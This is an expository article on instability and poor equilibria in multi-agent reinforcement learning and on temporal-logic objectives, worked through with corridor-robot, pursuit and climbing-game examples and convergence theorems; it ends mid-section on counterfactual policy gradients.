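# Unstable and undesired behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the use of temporal-logic objectives against it

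## Agents, rewards, games and temporal logic

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers have applied the approach to games such as Go and poker, to robotics and to autonomous driving. Learning is difficult because all the agents adjust at once. Their joint behaviour may never settle, or it may settle on a solution that serves the team badly, or on one that earns high rewards but that the designers did not want.

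Temporal logic comes from a different field, the checking of computer systems against an exact description of what they must do. It gives a precise meaning to statements about sequences of events, such as "the robots never collide" or "the parcel eventually arrives". Since about 2020 researchers have combined it with multi-agent reinforcement learning by giving agents a formula and training them to make it true as often as possible. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, presented what they describe as the first multi-agent learning technique for such formulas. Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, trained agents against varied opponents in simulated football and battle games, using formulas that also specify which agent's strategy must respond to which other agent's.

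A temporal-logic formula changes what the agents aim for, but they are still several learners in one game. It therefore matters how much of the bad behaviour comes from the objective and how much from the game.

### Learning from reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the single-agent setting as a loop in which an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and collects rewards as the environment responds. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and may be random, assigning a probability to every action in each state. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities beforehand and has to learn them by acting.

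What the agent tries to maximise is its expected return, the sum of its rewards over a run. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received after ten steps counts for about 3.5. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. If every run stops after a limited number of steps, γ can be 1, and the return is then the undiscounted sum of rewards.

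Q-learning reaches a policy by way of values. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, having seen a reward r and a new state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small step size. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. For one agent with finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the optimal values under certain conditions on α (Zhang, Yang and Başar's 2019 survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

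Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy π has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm shifts them in the direction that raises the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

The gradient on the right is the direction of change in θ that increases the probability of action a in state s, and Q weights it by how well that action turns out, so actions with good consequences become more frequent. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice in multi-agent experiments, is a method of this type.

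### Several learners in one game

Suppose robots A and B stand in open bays at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide and four cells long, and each has to reach the far bay. At every step a robot moves one cell forward, moves one cell back or stays put, so an unobstructed crossing takes five steps. If both drive in at once, they collide in the middle at the third step. A safety routine then picks one robot at random, backs that robot out, lets the other through and then sends the first one across. The run ends after 20 steps. The designer gives each robot 10 points for crossing and deducts 5 for a collision and 1 for every step until that robot has crossed, with no discounting.

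This is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Zhang and colleagues define it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given all the agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Together, the agents' policies form the joint policy. A's return now depends on B's policy as well as its own, so there is no best policy for A in isolation. The game is cooperative when all agents receive the same reward and competitive when one agent's gain is another's loss. The corridor is a mixed case because the agents have separate scores that partly conflict.

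It helps to restrict each robot to two plans: go at once, or wait until the other robot is out of the corridor.

| A | B | What happens | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | waits | A crosses at step 5, B at step 10 | 5 | 0 |
| waits | goes | B crosses at step 5, A at step 10 | 0 | 5 |
| goes | goes | Collision at step 3, crossings at steps 6 and 11 | −3.5 on average | −3.5 on average |
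| waits | waits | Neither crosses in 20 steps | −20 | −20 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write Vᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ for its policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the others. The condition is that, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′,

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ).

Both orderly crossings in the table are equilibria. The robot that waits gets nothing, but it would get −3.5 by driving in. Zhang and colleagues point out that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium and may have more than one. The corridor has two equilibria that are equally good for the pair but differ in which robot goes first, and the game gives the robots no basis for choosing between them.

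Exploitability measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as the largest gain any single agent could obtain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Low exploitability is evidence that a joint policy is stable, but not that it is good. When both robots go, either could wait instead and score 0 rather than −3.5, so the exploitability is 3.5. When both wait, it is 25, because a robot that sets off scores 5 rather than −20. The orderly crossings have zero exploitability.

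The simplest way to train the robots is to let each run Q-learning or a policy-gradient method by itself, as an independent learner, treating the other robot as part of the environment. The single-agent convergence proofs then no longer apply, because they assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, and B's behaviour changes while B is learning. This problem is called non-stationarity. Zhang and colleagues warn that independent learners may fail to converge but add that the results can be satisfactory in practice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), independent learning works for simple cooperative tasks but struggles in competitive or complex ones.

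A single controller that chose every robot's action would turn the game back into a one-agent problem. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten robots with three actions each have 59,049), and the controller would need to stay in contact with every robot while they worked. Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise, and the most common arrangement according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024). During training, the algorithm may use any information the simulator can supply, including the full state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

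*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says this arrangement resolves non-stationarity during training. That seems too strong except for teams with a common goal. Zhang and colleagues observe that central training does not simplify the analysis much when the agents' goals differ. Even with access to all the information, the algorithm still has no single quantity to maximise.

### Statements about runs

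Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes runs, the sequences of states through which a system passes. It starts from labels, basic facts that are true or false in each state. The corridor needs three: a means that A has crossed, b that B has crossed, and c that the two have collided. The ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine labels within a state, and four operators connect one step with later ones. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides, read them roughly as follows:

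- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.

F p is short for "true U p", and G p is short for ¬F¬p, which means there is no step at which p fails. U is stronger than the everyday "until" because it requires the second condition to hold eventually. The formula (¬b) U a is true only if A crosses at some point and B has not crossed before then. A designer could use it to give A right of way.

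For the corridor as a whole the specification is

F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c

or in words, A eventually crosses, B eventually crosses, and they never collide. The final part, G ¬c, is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. F a and F b are liveness properties, requirements that something good eventually happens. In an endless run no finite stretch can violate F a, since A might still cross later. The specification needs both kinds. Robots that never leave their bays satisfy G ¬c perfectly, and robots that collide and then get across one after the other satisfy F a ∧ F b.

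Standard LTL describes infinite runs, but most training takes place in episodes that end. Adalat and colleagues therefore use LTLf, which has the same operators but interprets them over finite runs. Under LTLf, F a requires A to cross before the episode ends, so a run that ends without A crossing has definitely failed. In the finite-run definition that Rafieioskouei and colleagues give, X p requires that a next step exist, so X c and X ¬c are both false at the last step of an episode. Over an infinite run, G F p means that p keeps recurring forever, as when a robot keeps returning to its charger. Over a finite run, it means only that p is true at the last step. A designer who copies a patrol requirement from infinite runs to finite ones therefore specifies only where the robot stops.

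A single run either meets a formula or does not. A joint policy can produce different runs, because both the policies and the environment may involve chance. Researchers therefore score a joint policy by its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run under it meets the formula.

### Points and formulas in the corridor

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a warehouse robot to argue that a hand-made reward mixes the problem of stating what the agent should accomplish with the separate problem of finding rewards that will lead it there. The points in the corridor were meant to do both, but which action they favour depends on the size of the collision penalty. Against a partner that drives straight in, a robot that also drives in earns on average 1.5 points minus the penalty, while a robot that waits earns 0. Waiting therefore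 earns more when the penalty is 5, but driving in earns more when the penalty is below 1.5.

With a penalty of 1, each robot does better by going, whichever of the two plans the other follows, so both going at once is the only equilibrium of the two-plan game. The robots then collide and earn 1 point between them, when they could earn 5 by taking turns. The penalty doesn't look like a mistake when the designer writes it down. Adalat and colleagues met a related problem in their experiments. As a baseline, they wrote reward functions by hand to capture the same objectives as their formulas as faithfully as possible, but they report that in practice these had a different set of equilibria.

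The specification has no penalty to tune. Both orderly crossings have satisfaction probability 1, while a collision or a standstill has satisfaction probability 0. The specification also drops the per-step penalty, so a run in which B delays crossing until step 20 counts as much as one in which it crosses at step 10. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this difference to the two kinds of objective, since a discounted reward depends on when the agent finishes its task, while a formula such as F a depends only on whether it does. A learning algorithm cannot use the formula directly. It needs an automaton to track which parts of the formula a run has already satisfied or violated. Adding the automaton's state to that of the Markov game gives the product game.

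With points or with a formula, the robots can still fail jointly, and they can do so in three ways.

The robots' behaviour may not settle. Suppose that after each run, both switch to the plan that would have worked best against what the other just did. If both went and collided, both wait next time. Neither then gets across, so both go on the following run. This cycle continues indefinitely under the original points, and also under the formula if both robots share it. Practical algorithms change their policies more gradually, and a chance difference between the robots may break the symmetry, but the objective does not guarantee that it will.

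The agents may also settle on a poor solution for the team. Suppose each robot must commit to a plan before seeing the other move, and has learned to choose its plan by a fair coin toss. A quarter of the runs end in collision, a quarter in a standstill, and the specification holds in the remaining half. Neither robot can improve on this alone, because either plan succeeds half the time against a partner that tosses a coin. This pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium with satisfaction probability 0.5, although the robots could achieve 1 together.

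Finally, the robots may settle on behaviour the designer did not want, as they do when they collide for a penalty of 1. The exploitability there is zero, so a test for stability would not detect the problem. The formula F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬c removes this case, since a robot that yields raises the satisfaction probability from 0 to 1. However, it covers only the requirements the designer thought to write, so it is also true of a run in which both robots cross safely and A then drives back and parks in the middle of the corridor.

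## Checking whether learning settles

Two corridor robots never settle if each always switches to the best reply to the other's last plan, because each switch in effect changes the other robot's environment.

### What one learner faces

Write P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for the probability of the next state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others take a₋ᵢ, and rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for agent i's expected reward. An independent learner takes no account of a₋ᵢ. The transitions and rewards it samples are averages over the other agents' current policies:

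Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums are over a₋ᵢ. P and rᵢ are the rules of the game and stay fixed, but the weights π₋ᵢ change whenever another agent updates its policy, and Pᵢ and Rᵢ generally change with them.

In the corridor, let q be the probability that B goes at once. A's expected score is 5 − 8.5q if it goes and −20(1 − q) if it waits. At q = 0.8, A does better by going (−1.8) than by waiting (−4). At q = 0.95, it does better by waiting (−1) than by going (−3.1). A modest change in B's behaviour therefore reverses A's best plan, even though the corridor has not changed.

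The convergence proof for Q-learning needs a fixed target. Each update is noisy, and a shrinking step size lets the noise average out around the true value. If agent B is still learning, agent A is averaging over several different environments, and the shrinking step size makes this worse by giving the latest evidence about B less and less weight. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) write in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* that independent learners are slow to adapt to the others' changing policies and have difficulty converging to a good one.

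Stored experience suffers in the same way. Many Q-learning systems keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. With one agent this is legitimate, since a transition recorded an hour ago came from the same environment as one recorded now. With several learners, an old transition came from an old Pᵢ. Suppose A's buffer holds 1,000 runs for each of its two plans, 800 from a period when B rarely went first and 200 from the present:

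| Runs in the buffer | Probability that B goes | A's average score for going | A's average score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older 800 | 0.2 | 3.3 | −16 |
| Latest 200 | 0.95 | −3.1 | −1 |
| All 1,000 | – | 2.0 | −13 |

Over the whole buffer, going looks much better than waiting, but against the present B it is better to wait. A shorter buffer reduces the error but leaves fewer data to learn from. Recording B's action along with A's keeps each record accurate, because P and rᵢ do not change, but A still has to account for how B acts now when valuing the states that follow. Methods such as PPO largely avoid stale records because they discard their data after a few updates, but A's best policy still changes as B learns.

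### A cycle in numbers

Learning can fail to converge even with no stored data, no sampling noise and only one equilibrium. In one example, a pursuer and an evader each simultaneously choose the left or right door, and the label m is true if they choose the same one. The pursuer's specification is F m and the evader's is G ¬m, so exactly one of them succeeds in every run. If the pursuer chooses left with probability ½ + x and the evader with probability ½ + y, the pursuer's satisfaction probability is ½ + 2xy and the evader's is ½ − 2xy. These add up to 1, so for learning purposes the game is zero-sum, because subtracting a constant from a payoff doesn't change its gradient. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players choose each door with equal probability.

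Let both follow their exact gradients, 2y for the pursuer and −2x for the evader, with step size η/2. At every step

x ← x + ηy and y ← y − ηx,

with both updates using the old values. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms 2ηxy and −2ηxy cancel. Every step therefore takes the pair further from equilibrium. At η = 0.1 the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step and the distance itself doubles in about 139 steps. The pair meanwhile circles the equilibrium once every 63 steps. If the pursuer starts by choosing left 60 per cent of the time and the evader by tossing a fair coin, then by about step 330 one of the probabilities has reached 0 or 1. After that the limits on probabilities keep play from spreading further, but the agents go on circling near the edge.

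A smaller step size only slows the outward spiral. At η = 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and adds about 3 per cent to the distance from the centre, compared with 37 per cent at η = 0.1. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a circle and still never reaches the centre. Temporal logic does not help here, because the cycle arises from the agents having opposite objectives, however precisely the formulas state them.

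### What the theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no update rule in a large class settles in every game. The class consists of uncoupled rules, in which each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Independent policy-gradient learners fit this description. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rules with no memory beyond the current strategies, and it requires convergence to be robust, meaning that small disturbances near the equilibrium die away exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give particular games, each with a single Nash equilibrium, and show that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges in every game of a family that includes one of them and all games close to it.

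One of their examples has three players in a ring, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 0.5. Suppose player 1 drifts to 0.52 for one action while the others stay at 0.5. A small change in player 3's payoffs would make this point the equilibrium, and in that altered game a convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest. But player 1's rule does not take player 3's payoffs as an input, so it must also leave player 1 at rest in the original game. By the same argument, no player's rule moves it back towards its equilibrium probability when only that player has drifted. The diagonal entries in the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium are therefore all zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability requires them all to have negative real parts, which is then impossible. Under the theorem's assumptions,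 at least one has a positive real part, so small disturbances grow.

The restriction to rules without randomness or memory matters. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, later showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods of play can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 wherever one exists. Under such a rule, each robot in the corridor could keep its plan if the last two runs were identical and no other plan would have served it better, and otherwise toss a coin. Eventually the robots would cross in an orderly way twice in a row and keep those plans from then on. But this is a random search, and with many agents and long policies it may take far too long to be useful.

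*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) gives a more specific result for policy gradients. It studies games in which a state vector responds linearly to all the agents' controls, and each agent tries to minimise a cost that is quadratic in the state and its own control. With one agent, policy gradient finds the optimum in this setting. The paper proves that with several agents, the joint gradient vanishes only at Nash equilibria, so learning cannot converge to any other point. But it may not converge to an equilibrium either. If an equilibrium is a saddle point of the learning process, attracting in some directions and repelling in others, then agents that start at random points close to it will, with probability 1, not converge to it. The proof assumes positive definite cost matrices, at least one agent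 able to stabilise the system, starting states that vary in every direction, and small enough step sizes.

An equilibrium can be a saddle because it only rules out gains from one agent changing its strategy alone. When all the agents update together, each one's update alters the others' gradients, and the combined effect can move them away from the equilibrium.

To find out how common such games are, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 random two-player systems at each of many parameter settings, with two policy parameters per player. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the systems had a saddle-point equilibrium. These percentages are weak evidence of how often practical systems fail, because they describe one family of small games, but they show that the counterexamples are not isolated cases. In two of the games, the researchers started both players near the equilibrium,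 and the players moved away into a stable cycle. The average of their policies over time did not match the equilibrium, so averaging would not have recovered it.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general impossibility result, which is also the one most easily overstated. It drops the condition that rules be uncoupled and allows any deterministic, continuous rule without memory. For a variant of rock-paper-scissors described by Kohlberg and Mertens in 1986, with two players and three actions each, it proves that no such rule has the game's Nash equilibria as its entire long-run behaviour. Some starting points must lead to a cycle, to a point that is not an equilibrium, or away from an equilibrium. The obstacle is topological, because the game's equilibria form a closed loop, the space of all strategies has no hole in it, and a continuous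 flow cannot draw the whole of such a space onto a loop. A second theorem extends the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the method works for ε up to about 0.09. Small changes to the payoffs do not remove the obstacle, so the games it covers are not isolated exceptions.

For exact equilibria, however, the impossibility theorem requires a degenerate game, one whose payoffs coincide in a way that almost no game's do. Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges in every non-degenerate game by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that the theorem depends on a demanding definition of convergence, under which progress has to be uniform across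 each connected set of equilibria. If each starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, convergent rules exist even for the degenerate game.

These rules, however, are hard to compute. A rule that moves towards a known equilibrium must first find it, and that problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge in all games has a single step this hard to compute, unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. They prove related hardness results for two families of rules and for rules whose progress can be tracked with an efficiently computable measure, but the general conjecture is open. Nobody has found an update rule that is efficient to compute at each step and reaches a Nash equilibrium from every start in every game.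 There are good grounds to doubt that one exists, but this does not show that learning cannot converge.

### Where learning does settle

Some kinds of learning provably converge in games with special structure, such as potential games. A potential game has a single function Φ such that, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its return changes by the same amount as Φ. If agents take turns improving their returns, Φ rises each time. With finitely many policies, the improvements must end, and they can end only at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve its return by changing its policy alone.

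The corridor with its original points is such a game. Φ can be set to 0 when both robots wait, 25 when they cross in either order and 21.5 when both go. If both are waiting and one sets off, Φ rises to 25 and neither gains by changing again. The robots alternate endlessly only when both switch at once, since Φ then goes from 0 to 21.5 and back to 0. A potential does not guarantee that learning will settle unless the agents take turns or move in small steps.

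Zhang and colleagues note that a team with a common reward is always a potential game, because the shared return serves as Φ. The same holds for a team with one shared specification, where Φ is the probability of satisfying it. A shared specification therefore removes the conflict that drives the pursuit cycle, though the team may still settle on a poor solution.

Two-player zero-sum games have a different kind of guarantee, which applies to strategies averaged over time. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the action that was best in hindsight. If both agents' average regret shrinks to zero, their averaged strategies approach an equilibrium, even if the strategies in use keep circling. Milionis and colleagues point to work in which this holds even when play is periodic, divergent or chaotic. But engineers usually deploy the last policy from training.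 To use the average, they would have to keep many past versions and draw one at random for each run, because averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour.

Some algorithms bring the current strategies themselves to equilibrium in zero-sum games. In the extra-gradient method, both agents take a trial step, measure their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. In the pursuit game, this changes the factor on the squared distance from 1 + η² to 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, the distance halves in about 139 steps, whereas the simple method doubles it in the same time. For zero-sum linear-quadratic games, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that updates in which one player leads and the other follows converge to the equilibrium from any permitted starting point.

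The guarantees weaken once agents have partly conflicting goals, as most robots with separate tasks do. Low-regret learning then leads on average only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by committing beforehand to one fixed action. An example would be a traffic light at the corridor that sends A first on half the runs and B first on the other half. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that uncoupled rules can reach such coordinated equilibria but cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium. They suggest, half in jest, that either the solution or the learning must involve some coordination.

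Zhang and colleagues report a dispute over whether convergence should be the main criterion for multi-agent algorithms. Some researchers aim instead for low regret or for good performance against a given class of partners. Convergence matters for a temporal-logic objective because a satisfaction probability applies only to a particular joint policy. A measured probability therefore has little meaning if the agents keep learning and their behaviour changes.

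### Independent learners that did well

Against this theory stands a good deal of practical success. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on 16 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings and shares a team reward, and the enemy is the game's built-in program at its hardest setting. They compared the results with published scores for MAPPO, a version of PPO whose value estimates use information about the whole battlefield during training. These are the median win rates, in per cent, after 10 million steps:

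| Scenario | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 99.9 |
| 2m vs 1z | 100 | 100 |

The MAPPO scores came from another team's paper, so implementation differences could explain part of the gap. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also built their own variant with a centralised value estimate, and it too did substantially worse on a selection of hard scenarios.

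They attribute much of the success to PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding an update once it has changed the probability of an action by more than a set proportion, here 20 per cent. Performance collapsed without clipping, and lowering the learning rate did not restore it. They argue that clipping suppresses the most damaging updates. This fits the formulas for Pᵢ and Rᵢ, because an agent's environment cannot change much in one update if the other agents' policies cannot change much.

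The result shows that agents can learn to play well despite non-stationarity, but the conditions were favourable. All the learners were on the same side with a common reward, which is the potential-game case, and the enemy did not learn. The agents also shared network parameters, so they were not fully independent despite the name, and the researchers adjusted some settings for each scenario. Win rates measure how well a team plays, not whether its policies have stopped changing. The scores date from 2020, so they are evidence that independent learning can work but do not rank today's methods.

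Lee and colleagues covered a wider range of games. They trained independent PPO and independent deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on four small tasks with five random seeds each and default settings. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, independent deep Q-learning performed strongly, and MAPPO also did well. In two-player Pong, independent deep Q-learning was one of two methods that won more than half their games. The exception was a chase in which three slow predators have to corner one fast prey, where the independent agents learned to perform well individually but failed to cooperate with their allies and compete with their enemies.

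Lee and colleagues' comment on Pong helps to explain the difference. A good player can position the paddle by watching the ball, almost regardless of how the opponent plays, so changes in the opponent's policy hardly alter the best reply. But where each predator should run depends on where the other two are going. Before training starts on a new task, a designer can ask whether an agent's best policy would change if the other agents changed theirs.

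### Signs in a training run

A first check is to plot each agent's return, or its satisfaction probability, over the course of training. In the pursuit game at η = 0.1, the pursuer's success rate rises and falls about every 32 steps. The swings begin between 0.49 and 0.51 and widen to between roughly 0.25 and 0.75 as the probabilities near their limits. One agent's peaks coincide with the other's troughs, which suggests a cycle between them rather than noise. Halving the step size helps identify the cause. Oscillation caused by overlarge steps should die out, while a cycle inherent in the game continues and takes about twice as many steps to repeat. A flat stretch does not establish that learning has settled, since Hart and Mas-Colell cite learning rules that stay close to equilibrium most of the time yet leave it infinitely often.

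Disagreement between random seeds is harder to interpret. In the corridor, half the seeds might end with A going first and half with B going first, with each pair stable. In the pursuit game, seeds differ because training stopped them at different points of the same cycle. Training each run for longer distinguishes the two cases, because the corridor pairs keep their order while the pursuit pairs keep changing. It also helps to look at each run individually, because cycles that are out of step cancel when averaged, so a plot of the mean over seeds can be nearly flat even when every run is oscillating.

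The most direct test is to freeze all the agents but one and retrain that one. Pᵢ and Rᵢ then stop changing, so the retrained agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Any gain it makes is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the exploitability of the joint policy. Suppose training on the pursuit game stops when the pursuer always goes left and the evader tosses a fair coin. Each succeeds half the time, as at equilibrium, so the returns do not show a problem. An evader retrained against this frozen pursuer learns to go right every time and raises its success rate from 0.5 to 1.

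The test has to cover every agent in turn. In this example, retraining the pursuer against the frozen evader gains nothing, because no choice of door does better than another against a fair coin. A small gain may also mean only that the retraining was too short or the algorithm too weak to find the improvement. The test changes one agent at a time, so it cannot detect an improvement that requires two agents to change together.

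## Checking whether a team has settled on a poor joint policy

A team with a shared reward can get stuck when only a joint change by several agents would improve its result. The agents' policies stop changing, even though the team earns much less than it could.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrated the problem with a small game that researchers still use as a test. Two agents each pick one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table. The averages show what each action earns against a partner that picks at random, which is roughly how a partner behaves early in training.

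| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

On these averages c is the best action for both agents, so they start by playing it together and get a payoff of 5. While agent 2 keeps playing c, agent 1 discovers that b raises the payoff to 6 and switches. Agent 2 then does best by switching to b as well, which raises the payoff to 7. Both agents stay with b, because if either one switches to a alone, the payoff drops to −30. The Q-learners in Claus and Boutilier's simulations followed this path.

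The pair (b, b) is a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, and reaching the payoff of 11 would require both agents to switch at once. A gradual drift towards a does not help much either, because if agent 2 mixes only a and b, agent 1 does best with a only when agent 2 plays it more than 73 per cent of the time.

Claus and Boutilier show that Q-learners in such common-reward games will almost surely reach an equilibrium if their exploration fades suitably, but they cannot say which one. Fading exploration lets the pair settle, but it also makes them less likely to escape from 7, since both agents must explore at the same moment to do so.

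A tester can detect this kind of trap by unfreezing two agents and letting a single controller choose actions for both. In the climbing game, the controller has nine pairs of actions to try. In a one-step game with ten agents and three actions each, checking every pair of agents means trying 405 combinations, compared with 59,049 for the whole team. However, this check misses improvements that require three or more agents to change together. Comparing random seeds takes less computation. If some runs of the same team end with a reward of 11 and others with 7, the runs that end with 7 are stuck on a worse joint policy.

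### Why the best action looks bad

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to a better one because each agent's action in the worse one does better when paired with arbitrary actions by its partners. This happens because each agent judges an action by its average outcome, including outcomes where its partners made mistakes.

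A related idea, the shadowed equilibrium, concerns the worst case instead. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, say that a joint policy shadows an equilibrium if one agent's deviation from the equilibrium can give a lower payoff than any single agent's deviation from that policy. In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to −30 if one agent deviates from (a, a) or (b, b), but no lower than 0 if one agent deviates from (c, c). So (c, c) shadows both equilibria, although it is not an equilibrium itself. When Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary independent Q-learning on the game 500 times, with the best exploration settings they could find, it reached the payoff of 11 in 16 per cent of trials.

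Partners' mistakes also continue after the agents have learned something, because they go on exploring. If each of n agents explores with probability ε at every step, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores on a given step is 19 per cent for two agents and 65 per cent for ten. An agent in the larger team may have learned its part perfectly and still, on most steps, receive a reward that reflects another agent's random action. This problem can worsen quickly as agents are added. In a game with noisy rewards and a penalty for failed coordination, Matignon and colleagues found that independent Q-learning reached an optimal joint action in 98 per cent of trials with three agents, but in only 6 per cent with four.

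Reducing exploration over time helps if the designer gets the schedule right. In another test, two agents received a reward of 10 if they matched on either of two good actions, or 2 if they both chose a safe third action. If each chose a different good action, they received a penalty of 100. Exploration depended on a temperature that was multiplied by a fixed factor at each repetition. With a factor of 0.9, no trial ended with an optimal pair of actions. The success rate was 97 per cent with a factor of 0.997, but only 73 per cent with 0.998.

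### Agents that stop contributing

An agent can't tell from a shared reward how much it contributed to the team's result. This is the credit-assignment problem. Lee and colleagues note that an independent learner may receive a large team reward after doing nothing. They compared team rewards with individual ones in their cooperative Space Invaders game and found that the team reward did little harm to independent learners. But the game is an easy test, because the two players can move past each other and score well without coordinating.

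The problem is worse when a beginner gets in the way. Suppose one robot delivers eight parcels an hour by itself, and two skilled robots would deliver 14. A second robot that is still learning blocks the first and cuts the total to six. For now the team does better when the learner stands still, so it learns to stand still and never becomes skilled. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, attribute teams' failures with new partners partly to this kind of free-riding during training. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. It also points out that many test-task generators do not guarantee that a task needs more than one agent. A high team return may therefore come from one agent. One can check this by replacing each agent in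 turn with one that does nothing and seeing whether the return falls.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) build a similar comparison into training. As Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, describe it, the method compares the value of what the team did with the average value if agent i alone had acted differently:

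Aᵢ = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

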